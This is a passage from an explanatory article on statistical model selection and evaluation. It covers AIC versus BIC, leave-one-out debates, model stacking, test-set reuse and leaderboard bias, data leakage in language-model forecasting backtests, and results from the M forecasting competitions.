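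This growing penalty makes BIC consistent, which means that if the true model is on the list, the chance of choosing it approaches 100% as the data increase. BIC keeps one unnecessary parameter about 3% of the time with 100 cases and about 0.2% of the time with 10,000. For AIC, the figure stays at 16%.

Leave-one-out is inconsistent for the same reason as AIC. Jun Shao showed in *Linear Model Selection by Cross-Validation* (1993) that cross-validation can be made consistent in linear regression by leaving out a share of the cases that approaches 100% as the data grow. For example, we might fit the models to 1,000 cases out of 10,000, but to only about 32,000 out of a million. Fitting to so few cases exaggerates the harm done by unnecessary parameters, which makes them easier to detect. However, the models we score are then much worse than the ones we could fit to all the data.

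Consistency makes predictions worse when a real effect is small. Suppose we have n = 10,000 measurements with a variance of 1, and choose between fixing their mean at 0 and estimating it. The table shows how much each method adds to the expected squared error of a prediction, compared with knowing the true mean. The unit is 1/n, which is what always estimating the mean would add.

| True mean, in standard errors from 0 | Always estimate | Choose by AIC | Choose by BIC |
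|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.27 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

BIC does best if the true mean is exactly 0 and much worse if it is 3 standard errors away, because BIC then fixes the mean at 0 about half the time. More data would make an effect of that size clear, but a smaller effect would then fall near the cut-off. BIC's worst case therefore grows without limit as the sample grows, while AIC's stays at about 1.65.

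Yuhong Yang proved in *Can the Strengths of AIC and BIC Be Shared?* (2005) that no method can fully combine BIC's consistency with AIC's low worst-case prediction error. A consistent method must become stricter as data accumulate, so there are always real effects just too small for it to keep. Its worst-case prediction error in large samples is therefore higher than AIC's. Yang also showed that averaging models, weighted by their posterior probabilities, doesn't avoid the problem.

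### The dispute over leave-one-out

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, think that leave-one-out's inconsistency is worse than most people realise. One example compares models A and B on coin tosses that are exactly half heads, the best possible evidence for A. The table gives A's lead under leave-one-out as a ratio, for comparison with the Bayes factor.

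| Number of tosses | Bayes factor for A | Leave-one-out ratio for A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 2.7 |

The leave-one-out ratio never exceeds 2.72, which corresponds to a weight of 73% on A. With more tosses, B's estimate of the chance of heads gets closer to 0.5. Its disadvantage on each toss shrinks in proportion, so its total disadvantage stays at about one unit.

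Extra evidence for A can even reduce its lead. If B uses another widely used prior, which favours chances near 0 and 1, A's lead falls from 1.39 units after one head and one tail to 1.05 after five of each. Gronau and Wagenmakers find a similar limit for a law such as "all swans are white". After 100 swans, all white, the Bayes factor favours the law by 101 to 1 over a model with a uniform prior, but the leave-one-out ratio favours it by only 2.7 to 1. They argue that each leave-one-out prediction uses all the other observations, which helps the more flexible model more.

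Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) reply in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* that this property is known and unimportant. B contains A as a special case, so once B's estimate of the chance of heads is about 0.5, they see little difference between reporting that A is best and reporting B with that estimate. They would usually keep the larger model for predictions, provided it passes checks against the data, because it makes some allowance for the smaller one being wrong.

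Vehtari and colleagues also object to assuming that the true model is on the list, which they think almost never happens in practice. Leave-one-out doesn't need this assumption, but it does assume that future data will resemble the present data, which can cause other problems. If all the swans observed so far are white, leave-one-out in effect assumes that future ones will be too, even though a few black swans could easily have been missed. They accept that cross-validation is a poor way to choose between models that differ only slightly. Detecting a small difference with leave-one-out can take far more data than estimating the relevant parameter precisely.

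In their *Rejoinder* (2019), Gronau and Wagenmakers say that psychologists usually want to test theories and use predictions only as a means to that end. They add that a Bayes factor compares models with each other and doesn't require any of them to be true. If it did, they argue, the same objection would apply to the prior probabilities that defenders of leave-one-out assign to parameter values within a model.

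Much of the dispute arises because people compare models for different purposes. If the coin is fair, B's expected log score after 10,000 tosses is only about 0.00005 per toss worse than A's, so anyone who just wants to predict the next toss can use either. Someone testing whether people can sense a hidden picture needs to know whether the success rate is exactly 50%, and leave-one-out can never provide strong evidence that it is. A Bayes factor can, although its size depends on how the prior distributes probability over other success rates.

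Some researchers use both leave-one-out cross-validation and Bayes factors. *Hierarchical Bayesian Regression for experimental psychology* does so to check whether its conclusions depend on the priors. But *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, which compares methods for choosing models of evolution, concludes that Bayes factors are inadequate for finding the model closest to the truth when none is exactly right. It recommends leave-one-out instead.

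### Combining models instead of choosing

If the aim is prediction, we may not need to choose at all. Stacking combines several models' forecasts, with weights that give the best cross-validated score. For the ten tosses, we look for the weight w on model B that minimises

−Σ ln[(1 − w) × A's probability + w × B's probability]

where the sum runs over the tosses and each probability is the model's leave-one-out forecast for the toss that occurred. A always gives 0.5, while B gives 7/11 for each head and 3/11 for each tail. The best weight is 0.44, which gives probabilities of 0.56 for each head and 0.40 for each tail. The total is 6.81, better than A's 6.93 or B's 7.06. This overstates the benefit a little, because we chose the weight using the same tosses.

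Bayesian model averaging, the older approach, weights each model by its posterior probability, while stacking looks for the best mixture. Here both methods give B a weight of 0.44, but they can behave very differently with more data. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) explain in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that when no model on the list is true, Bayesian model averaging eventually gives all the weight to the single model closest to the truth under the log score.

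In the earlier example, 80% of outcomes come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the rest from one with a standard deviation of 10. If the two candidate models are exactly these distributions, the expected log score (lower is better) is 11.3 for the narrow one and 3.3 for the wide one, so Bayesian model averaging eventually uses only the wide one. Stacking learns to mix them 80 to 20, which lowers the expected score to 2.2 because each model is right about some of the data.

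Stacking also works with other proper scores, such as the CRPS, but Yao and colleagues prefer the log score. Based on simulations and real examples, they recommend stacking over Bayesian model averaging when the true model is not among the candidates.

Stacking weights do not show how plausible each model is. In their rejoinder, Gronau and Wagenmakers consider 20 tosses with ten heads and three models, which restrict the chance of heads to below 25%, between 25% and 75%, and above 75%. The middle model has a posterior probability of 99%, but stacking gives it a weight of zero and the others half each. When we hide a head, nine heads and ten tails remain, and the middle model gives the hidden toss a 0.479 probability of heads. An even mixture of the two extreme models gives it 0.498. The mixture makes sensible forecasts even though both of its models are almost certainly wrong.

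A combination of models is also harder to interpret than a single model. Choi and colleagues note that many applications require one model, for example when researchers need to explain their results or report the model's estimates.

### Two causal stories with the same score

Suppose a survey measures how much people exercise, x, and how good their mood is, y. On scales where both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. One explanation is that exercise improves mood:

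y = 0.8x + noise

Another is that people in a good mood exercise more:

x = 0.8y + noise

In each case the noise is normal with a variance of 0.36 and is independent of the cause. To find the probability density of a pair (x, y) under the first explanation, we multiply the density of x by the density of y given x. Apart from a constant, minus the logarithm of the result is

x²/2 + (y − 0.8x)²/0.72 = (x² − 1.6xy + y²)/0.72

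The right-hand side stays the same if we swap x and y, so the second explanation gives each pair the same density as the first. This remains true if we estimate the numbers from data, because each model then has five parameters and can produce every joint normal distribution. The two maximum-likelihood fits therefore give the same score as each other for any person, whether in the survey or left out. More data of the same kind will never separate the models. The marginal likelihood won't separate them either if the priors treat the two directions alike.

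But the models give different predictions for what would happen if a doctor persuaded people to exercise two units more than average. Under the first, their mood would be 1.6 units above average, while under the second it wouldn't change. Both models predict a mood 1.6 units above average for someone who already exercises that much.

An experiment can settle the question. Suppose researchers randomly assign each person an amount of exercise, drawn from the same distribution as in the survey, and everyone complies. If exercise improves mood, the first model's expected log score for mood is better by 0.51 per person. If it doesn't, the second model's is better by 1.27. Twenty or thirty people would usually be enough to tell which model is right. Scores can therefore compare causal explanations, but only on data from an intervention whose effects the explanations disagree about.

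Without an experiment, we have to choose between the models using other knowledge, such as which event came first. If the noise is not normally distributed, its shape can sometimes indicate the causal direction, but only if we can rule out a common cause of both variables.

### The best predictor may be the wrong explanation

Even when the direction of causation is known, the model closest to the truth may not predict best, as Galit Shmueli argues in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010). Expected squared error has three parts: the noise in the outcome, the systematic error from using the wrong model, and the error from estimating parameters with limited data. A scientist looking for an explanation mainly wants to reduce the systematic error, while a forecaster wants the lowest total and may accept some systematic error to reduce the estimation error.

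In the earlier regression with 20 cases, for example, the smaller model could predict better even when the eight inputs it left out had real effects. It would then be the better choice for forecasting, but it would be a mistake to conclude that those inputs have no effect.

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Leo Breiman complained that statisticians drew conclusions from models whose assumptions they had hardly tested, and argued that predictive accuracy should be the main test. His case is strong against models that predict badly, because a poor description of the data is a poor basis for explaining them. But he also recognised that many different models can predict about equally well. With 30 possible inputs, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and he noted that many of them usually fit within 1% of the best. Each gives a different account of which inputs matter,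 and a tiny lead in accuracy is a weak reason to believe the most accurate model's account.

An important effect can also make very little difference to a score. Suppose a treatment halves the risk of death from 2% to 1%, and doctors give it to a random half of patients. A model that forecasts both risks exactly has an expected Brier score of 0.01475. A model that leaves out the treatment and forecasts 1.5% for everyone has an expected score of 0.014775. The difference is 0.000025, although treating 10,000 patients would save about 100 lives.

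The gap is so small because the score measures how well we can predict who will die, and deaths are mostly unpredictable with or without the treatment. We would need to score the two models on about 18,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Comparing the death rates in the two groups directly would take only about 4,600.

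## How can a held-out score still mislead?

A held-out score can make a model look better at prediction than it is. This can happen when people reuse a test set, either by scoring many models on it and reporting the best or by using its scores to guide their next attempt. It can also happen through leakage, when information about the test outcomes reaches a model before it is scored.

### The best of a hundred models

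Suppose 100 models are equally good, and each model's average score on a test set differs from its expected score by an independent normal error. The model with the luckiest error wins, and on average it looks about 2.5 standard errors better than it is. If Brier scores on single cases have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the test has 1,000 cases, the standard error is 0.008, so the winner's score is about 0.02 too low. The bias grows slowly with the number of models, from 1.5 standard errors for 10 models to 3.2 for 1,000.

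Real models tend to do badly on the same cases, so much of the luck in which cases are sampled affects their scores in the same way. If any two models' scores have a correlation of 0.82, as in an earlier example, the best-scoring of 100 models looks better than it really is by only 1.1 standard errors. Large true differences between the models also reduce this bias, because luck then has less effect on which model wins.

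The simplest remedy is to score the chosen model again on cases that were not used to choose it. With plenty of data, we can fit the models on one part, choose between them on a second (often called the validation set), and score the chosen model on a third.

With less data, we can use nested cross-validation:

1. Set aside one fold.
2. Compare all the models by cross-validation on the remaining data, and choose the best.
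3. Fit that model to all the remaining data, and score it on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for every fold, and average the scores.

With 100 models and five folds at both levels, nested cross-validation takes 2,505 fits, compared with 500 for ordinary cross-validation. Each round may choose a different model, so the result estimates how well we do by trying 100 models and keeping the best. (Bates and colleagues use the same name for a method that estimates the uncertainty of a score.) *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) cites Varma and Simon (2006) and Cawley and Talbot (2010) for the finding that reporting the cross-validation score used to choose the model gives an inflated estimate.

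A long search can lead to a worse choice if a model that scores well by luck replaces a better one found earlier. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked for this effect in large collections of past searches for the best model settings, and checked each choice on separate test data. About 60% of the searches showed no such harm.

### Correcting a leaderboard

Public leaderboards rank AI models by their scores on a fixed set of tasks, usually without retesting the winner on new ones. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) use the existing results to estimate the winner's bias, which is how much luck adds to the top score. They draw a random sample of the tasks, allowing repeats, rank all the models again on that sample, and record how far the new leader's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full test. Their estimate is the average excess over thousands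 of samples, adjusted for sample size.

The samples have to be smaller than the test. Small gaps between the leading models are partly luck, and using full-sized samples would mean treating them as real. In smaller samples, the noise is much larger than these gaps, so models of nearly equal ability swap ranks about as often as they would on new tests. For a test of 500 tasks, each sample should contain 268. The added noise also inflates the average excess, so Xu and colleagues multiply it by √(268/500), or 0.73.

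On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks with results for 173 models, the method lowered the top score from 79.2% of tasks solved, which two models shared, to 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9 points of estimated luck. Thirteen models were too close to the top for the method to separate them. Across 14 leaderboards, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

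To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose the leader on half of the tasks and scored it again on the other half. The average error in the leader's score was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. The correction can't account for models missing from the table, such as the many versions that some developers test in private.

On Chatbot Arena, people vote between the answers of two anonymous AI models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before it released Llama 4, and that the site let some developers publish only their best result. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site. If 27 versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will look, on average, 2.0 standard errors better than it is.

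Versions of one model are seldom independent, so the right correction is hard to know. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026), 27 related versions require the same allowance for luck as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. Since outsiders know neither the number of versions nor their similarity, Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden versions there could be, under different assumptions, before a lead stopped being significant. Often the correction doesn't matter because the lead is too small to be significant even without it. This was true of 391 of the 394 pairs of adjacent models they examined on another leaderboard.

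### When one score guides the next attempt

So far, the list of models did not depend on the test results. But people often look at a test score, change their model and test it again on the same data, which can make the score much more misleading.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an extreme example with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases. Each case had 10,000 variables and a yes-or-no label, all generated at random, so no model could be expected to be right more than half the time on new cases. The simulated analyst kept each variable that had a noticeable correlation with the label in the training data and a similar one, in the same direction, in the held-out data. A model combining 500 of these variables was right on over 63% of the held-out cases.

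The 63% comes from combining many chance relationships. Each variable passes the check in both data sets by chance about 5% of the time, so about 500 of the 10,000 pass. In the held-out data, a typical variable that passes is related to the label by about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015 standard deviations of the variable. Used alone, it would be right 50.6% of the time. When the 500 variables are combined, their chance relationships all point toward the correct label, while their noise partly cancels. The combined signal is √500 × 0.015, or 0.34 standard deviations, and a normal variable falls below 0.34 about 63% of the time. The analyst used the held-out data only for a small check on each variable, but together the checks revealed a lot about the chance patterns in that data.

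Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

- If a model's training score is close to its held-out score, the analyst sees only the training score.
- If the two differ by more than a threshold, the analyst sees the held-out score with some random noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget.
- When the budget runs out, the answers stop.

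The analyst therefore learns almost nothing about the held-out cases except when the training score is misleading. The number of questions the method can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, provided that few of those questions use up the budget. In the simulation, the method prevented the false 63% accuracy, but an accuracy it reported could be off by up to 4 percentage points, the threshold Dwork and colleagues had chosen.

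Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a simpler safeguard for leaderboards in 2015, called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the best so far. Researchers get much the same protection without special software if they ignore everything except clear improvements. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this protection weakens when a leaderboard ranks models on many criteria at once. A model can then be the best by many different measures, so many more submissions produce informative feedback.

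When the number of criteria is fixed, the test set size needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to that logarithm, the size needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions instead. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by about 32.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four real leaderboards. They submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two AI models should answer each question, then used the feedback to build one final entry. In 49% of trials, this entry came first on the reused tasks but not on held-out ones when the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score. The figure was 95% when the leaderboard revealed task-by-task results for every entry that beat each earlier entry on at least one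 task. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development, without a deliberate attack, runs into the same problem.

### How much harm has reuse done?

Reusing a test set misleads less than the theory might suggest, at least when the test is large. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

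Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. Reuse of the old images as test data would not explain the pattern of results. If researchers had been fitting their models to quirks of those images, the later models would have gained little on the new ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones, and the order of the models hardly changed.

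Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions, provides a cleaner test. Entrants see their scores on a public part of the test set during a competition, but their scores on a private part, hidden until the end, decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of entries, and found little sign of overfitting to the public part. Even among the highest-scoring entries, the effect on accuracy was typically less than one percentage point.

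The 29 competitions that used log scores looked much the same, although Kaggle had released only average scores, so the researchers couldn't calculate how much of each gap was due to chance. The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or public and private parts that didn't match. In one, the whole test set came from the brain recordings of seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least about 10,000 test cases, but note that a reliable recommendation would need broader study.

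Fregonara and colleagues have since directly tested the effect of choosing a model's settings on the test set. They trained 36,000 image and language models, covering 40 combinations of model type and data set. For each combination, they tried 30 random settings at a time and compared the setting that did best on the test set with the one that did best on a separate validation set. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points. In 35 of the 40 combinations, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

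When every type of model had its settings chosen on the test set, the ranking barely changed. The same type came first on all five data sets, and only two pairs of neighbours swapped places. But when only one type had its settings chosen this way, it overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases. A comparison is therefore particularly unreliable when only one side has been tuned on the test set. The experiment tried random settings, and a search that learns from earlier scores could distort the comparison more.

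The reassuring results and the leaderboard corrections are compatible because the effect of chance on a score depends heavily on the size of the test. An accuracy of 79% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points with 500 cases, but only 0.4 with 10,000. A chance deviation of one standard error could easily decide which model leads a 500-task leaderboard, but it would be hard to notice on most Kaggle tests.

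### Leakage

Leakage can make a held-out score misleading even if we score only one model, once. It often comes from preparing the data before splitting it. In the earlier example with 100 cases and 50 useless inputs, suppose the outcome has a variance of 1. If we keep the input that best fits all 100 cases and only then run leave-one-out, the cross-validated squared error is about 0.95, which looks better than the 1.00 from always forecasting the mean. On new data, the model's squared error is about 1.07. The cross-validated error is too low because each held-out case had already helped to choose the input.

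A held-out score can also mislead when test cases are duplicated in the training data. Suppose one model has an expected Brier score of 0.20 on new cases and its rival has 0.19, but a tenth of the test cases also appear in the training data. If the first model has memorised those cases perfectly and the rival has memorised nothing, the first scores 0.18 and appears better than the rival. Two photographs of the same person, or two slightly different copies of one news story, can have a similar effect when one is in the training data and the other is in the test data.

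A model may also use inputs that nobody would have had at the time of the forecast. An antibiotic prescription predicts pneumonia very well, but doctors write it after the diagnosis. Later revisions to the data cause the same problem less visibly. In 2002 the energy company Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. A model tested on those years could receive numbers that no investor had seen at the time.

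*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By 2024 their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The list covers only papers that somebody has checked, so it doesn't show what share of all papers have leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in several studies that predicted civil wars, the complex models no longer did much better than logistic regression.

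Leakage, like tuning on the test set, can raise many scores without changing the ranking. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes a test of 47 public language models on 3,691 questions, in both original and paraphrased wording. A model that had only memorised the original text should do worse on the paraphrases. The rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. However, models deliberately trained on the test questions moved sharply in the ranking. As with tuning, the ranking is most likely to be distorted when one model has an advantage that the others lack.

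### When the world changes after the test

Even when nobody made a mistake in testing a model, its score can also mislead if the world has since changed, because the score was right for the test cases but no longer applies. Leakage is a testing mistake that makes the score wrong from the start, even for cases just like those in the test.

Suppose a tenth of a clinic's patients have a certain disease, and a model forecasts 10% for everyone. Its expected Brier score is 0.09. A year later, a fifth of the patients have the disease, and the same forecast scores 0.17. Of that 0.08 rise, 0.07 comes from the outcome becoming harder to predict, since even someone who knew the new rate and forecast 20% would score 0.16. The remaining 0.01 comes from using an outdated forecast.

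A fresh test on cases from the same source would expose leakage but not a later change. Data from a new time or place may reveal either, but a worse score doesn't show which one caused it. Recht and colleagues could separate them only because they had many models to compare, and their argument was still indirect. Roelofs and colleagues suggested, based on the unmatched Kaggle competitions, that such differences between data sets may be a more pressing problem than reuse.

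### Asking a language model about the past

People have begun to make forecasts with language models such as ChatGPT, which are trained on huge amounts of text. Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often run a backtest, in which they ask the model to forecast events whose outcomes are already known. This works only if the model has no information about what happened after the supposed forecast date.

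The choice of questions can reveal the answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so someone who gets this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because a "yes" could not have been settled yet. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had this kind of flaw, as did at least 10% in another.

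Questions written afterwards from news reports cause a different problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One set included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Even weak models that relied on shortcuts answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in this set correctly.

Many forecasting systems can also search the web, with an instruction to return only pages from before a certain date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo with dates limited to January to September 2024. One result was dated January but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, announced that October. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and search engines often don't know when a page first appeared.

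Removing such pages would not solve the whole problem, because today's search engines also rank the old pages that remain. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The ranking can therefore give clues about later events.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions that would have been settled by the time of the backtest, whatever the answer. For searches, they suggest using an older or simpler search method on a fixed collection of reliably dated pages. Such a method is less likely to reveal hints about later events, but it may also find much less of what a forecaster needs.

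Even without a search engine, a model may have information from after its stated training cutoff. Developers publish the cutoff mainly to warn users that the model may be out of date. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a mid-November meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. It could have guessed the date, since the visit was already under discussion in October. It is safest to test a model only on events from after its release.

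### Why a drop after the cutoff proves little

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, people suspect that its training data included the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried this check on questions that could not have leaked. For each of five leading models, they used only questions resolved at least 30 days after its cutoff. They split these into an earlier and a later half, as if the cutoff lay between them, and measured the model's lead over the average human forecast in each half. Four of the five models had a larger lead on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score, so the check would have wrongly suggested leakage in all four.

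Models forecast less well as events get further from their training cutoff, probably because their training data goes out of date. A model trained on data up to December has more relevant information about January than about August, so it can forecast January's events better without having seen any answers. Leakage and legitimate recent information both make scores better before the cutoff than after it.

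More data won't separate them. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on questions resolved before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. The difference could be entirely honest. It could also be that the model would honestly have scored 0.20 on the earlier questions and gained 0.05 by leakage, or would have scored 0.25 and gained 0.10. In every case we observe only

observed score = honest score − gain from leakage

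A million questions would make the observed score of 0.15 very precise, but the score without leakage could still be anywhere from 0.15 to 1. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage. The earlier questions could have been harder, with leakage lowering their score enough to match the later one.

### What half an answer is worth

Leakage doesn't have to reveal the whole answer to distort a score. Let h be the honest forecast and y the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Zhang and Stadie suppose that leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome:

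p = (1 − w)h + wy

Subtracting y from both sides gives p − y = (1 − w)(h − y). Squaring this shows that the Brier score falls from (h − y)² to (1 − w)²(h − y)², so the gain from leakage is

(h − y)² × (1 − (1 − w)²) = (h − y)² × w(2 − w)

Under the Brier score, a forecast that moves a fraction w of the way to the outcome gets w(2 − w) of the improvement that knowing the outcome completely would give. Moving halfway gives 75% of that improvement, and moving 30% of the way gives 51%. For example, suppose a forecast made without knowing the outcome is 0.4 and the event happens, so the Brier score is 0.36. Moving halfway to 1 makes the forecast 0.7 and lowers the score to 0.09, an improvement of 0.27 out of a possible 0.36. The fractions depend on the scoring rule. Under the log score, the same move lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.36, which is 61% of the full improvement.

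Leakage can distort the Brier score most on questions the model would otherwise have got badly wrong. When an event happens, leakage can improve the score for that question by at most 0.01 if the model would otherwise have forecast 0.9, but by up to 0.81 if it would have forecast 0.1. A few surprising events that the news covered heavily could therefore account for most of the distortion.

To test these ideas, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a language model on the same news-style documents, but only one copy's documents included the outcomes. With 64 such documents per question, the copy trained with the outcomes had a Brier score 0.063 better than the other. With one document the gain was about 0.01, and with none there was no difference. The formula predicted the gains fairly well but overstated them on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of its training documents.

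### Measuring leakage with outside information

If we know a model's cutoff date, we can measure leakage by comparing its scores on questions from just before and just after that date. Leaked answers stop at the cutoff, while the model's other knowledge should fade gradually. If the score suddenly gets worse there, after allowing for gradual change, leakage is the likely cause. The size of the jump measures leakage only for questions near the cutoff.

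Another way to estimate leakage is to use a control model that cannot have seen any of the answers. Suppose the control's average Brier score worsens by 0.03, from 0.19 on the earlier questions to 0.22 on the later ones, while the tested model's score worsens by 0.05, from 0.15 to 0.20. If both scores would have worsened by the same amount without leakage, then leakage accounts for the extra 0.02, and a fair score for the tested model on the earlier questions is 0.17.

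The control doesn't have to be as good as the other model, but the passage of time must affect both models' scores in the same way. If a weak model knows little about recent events, its score will change little as those events grow older. If it changed by only 0.01, we would attribute 0.04 to leakage. In one of Zhang and Stadie's comparisons, replacing a carefully matched control with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the estimated leakage to 0.055.

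With the matched control, five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check showed no significant leakage. These results rule out only large effects, because the smallest leakage the tests could reliably detect was between about 0.05 and 0.10. In the training experiment, one document per question produced leakage of about 0.01, which is below that range.

Zhang and Stadie found one jump, of 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), at the December 2025 cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although only 60 questions fell on one side of the cutoff. That estimate came from comparing GPT-5.5 with two other OpenAI models whose forecasts were recorded before the events took place. The jump was 0.034 and not significant when they compared GPT-5.5 with models from other companies. A jump can also exaggerate the gain per question. In the training experiment, it was 0.052 when the true average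 gain was 0.024, partly because most of the leaked answers were "no" and the model had become too ready to say "no" to later questions as well.

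## What have live forecasting contests shown?

If everyone records their forecasts before the outcomes exist, no forecast can contain a leaked answer, and nobody can have tuned a model on the test cases. This avoids the main difficulty with backtests of language models. Contests also set a common deadline, so entrants usually answer the same questions with much the same news available.

When a live contest has many entrants, the winner is partly lucky, and some entrants may have copied a betting market. The organisers choose the questions, which may differ a lot from those that forecast users care about. Results also take time, so some models are out of date before anyone can score them.

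The outcomes may also be few and closely connected. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares probabilities from the day before the election. One set came from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier contests, whose forecasts Good Judgment sells. The other came from prices on Polymarket, a betting site. Over 16 races, the average Brier score was 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where the race was still too close to call. Nearly three quarters of that gap comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters gave the winning Democrats a better chance than Polymarket did. A single national swing could explain all three results, so they are weaker evidence than three unrelated successes.

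### Past fit and complexity in the M competitions

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised a series of contests, known as the M competitions, since 1982. The first was not strictly live, because the later figures already existed when the forecasters made their predictions. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) describes how experts in 24 methods forecast up to 1,001 series of business, economic and population figures. Most methods ran automatically, but the Box–Jenkins method requires an analyst to study each series and pick a model for it. This took more than an hour per series, so its users forecast only 111.

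*M1 competition*, a summary from the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center, reports that complex methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, and that combinations of methods did better, on average, than the methods they combined.

A model's fit to past data was also a poor guide to its forecasting accuracy. Makridakis (1995), in *Forecasting accuracy and system complexity*, reports a correlation of about 0.2 between fit and accuracy over the next three values, so fit accounted for only about 4% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was close to 0.1 five steps ahead and zero by twelve. The models' prediction intervals were also too narrow. In one study, 17% of outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals one step ahead, and 26% fell outside them six steps ahead.

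Box–Jenkins models often predicted less accurately than exponential smoothing, which forecasts a series from an average of its past values, with the most weight on recent ones. This seemed impossible to some theorists because many versions of exponential smoothing are special cases of Box–Jenkins models, so the more general models can always fit the past at least as well. Makridakis attributes their worse predictions to patterns that changed after the fitting, but overfitting could have the same effect.

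The early contests compared single-number forecasts, and the ranking depended on the measure of accuracy. One measure, the average percentage error, favours forecasts that are too low. Suppose sales are equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150. The expected error is 44% for a forecast of 100 but only 39% for a forecast of 50, because an error of 50 counts as 100% when sales are 50 but only 33% when they are 150.

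For a long time, machine learning did no better than the older complex methods. In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) tested it on 1,045 monthly series from the third competition and found that traditional statistical methods were more accurate at every horizon.

The results began to change with the fourth competition, in 2018, which had 100,000 series. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid method that applied exponential smoothing to each series and trained a neural network on many series at once. His method was nearly 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, a plain average of three smoothing methods. Entries that used only machine learning still did badly.

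In the fifth competition, in 2020, contestants predicted Walmart's sales in about 42,000 related series. Machine learning methods won outright, and most of the leading entries used boosted decision trees. The winner's error was more than 20% below that of the best simple benchmark, but fewer than one in ten of the roughly 5,500 teams beat that benchmark.

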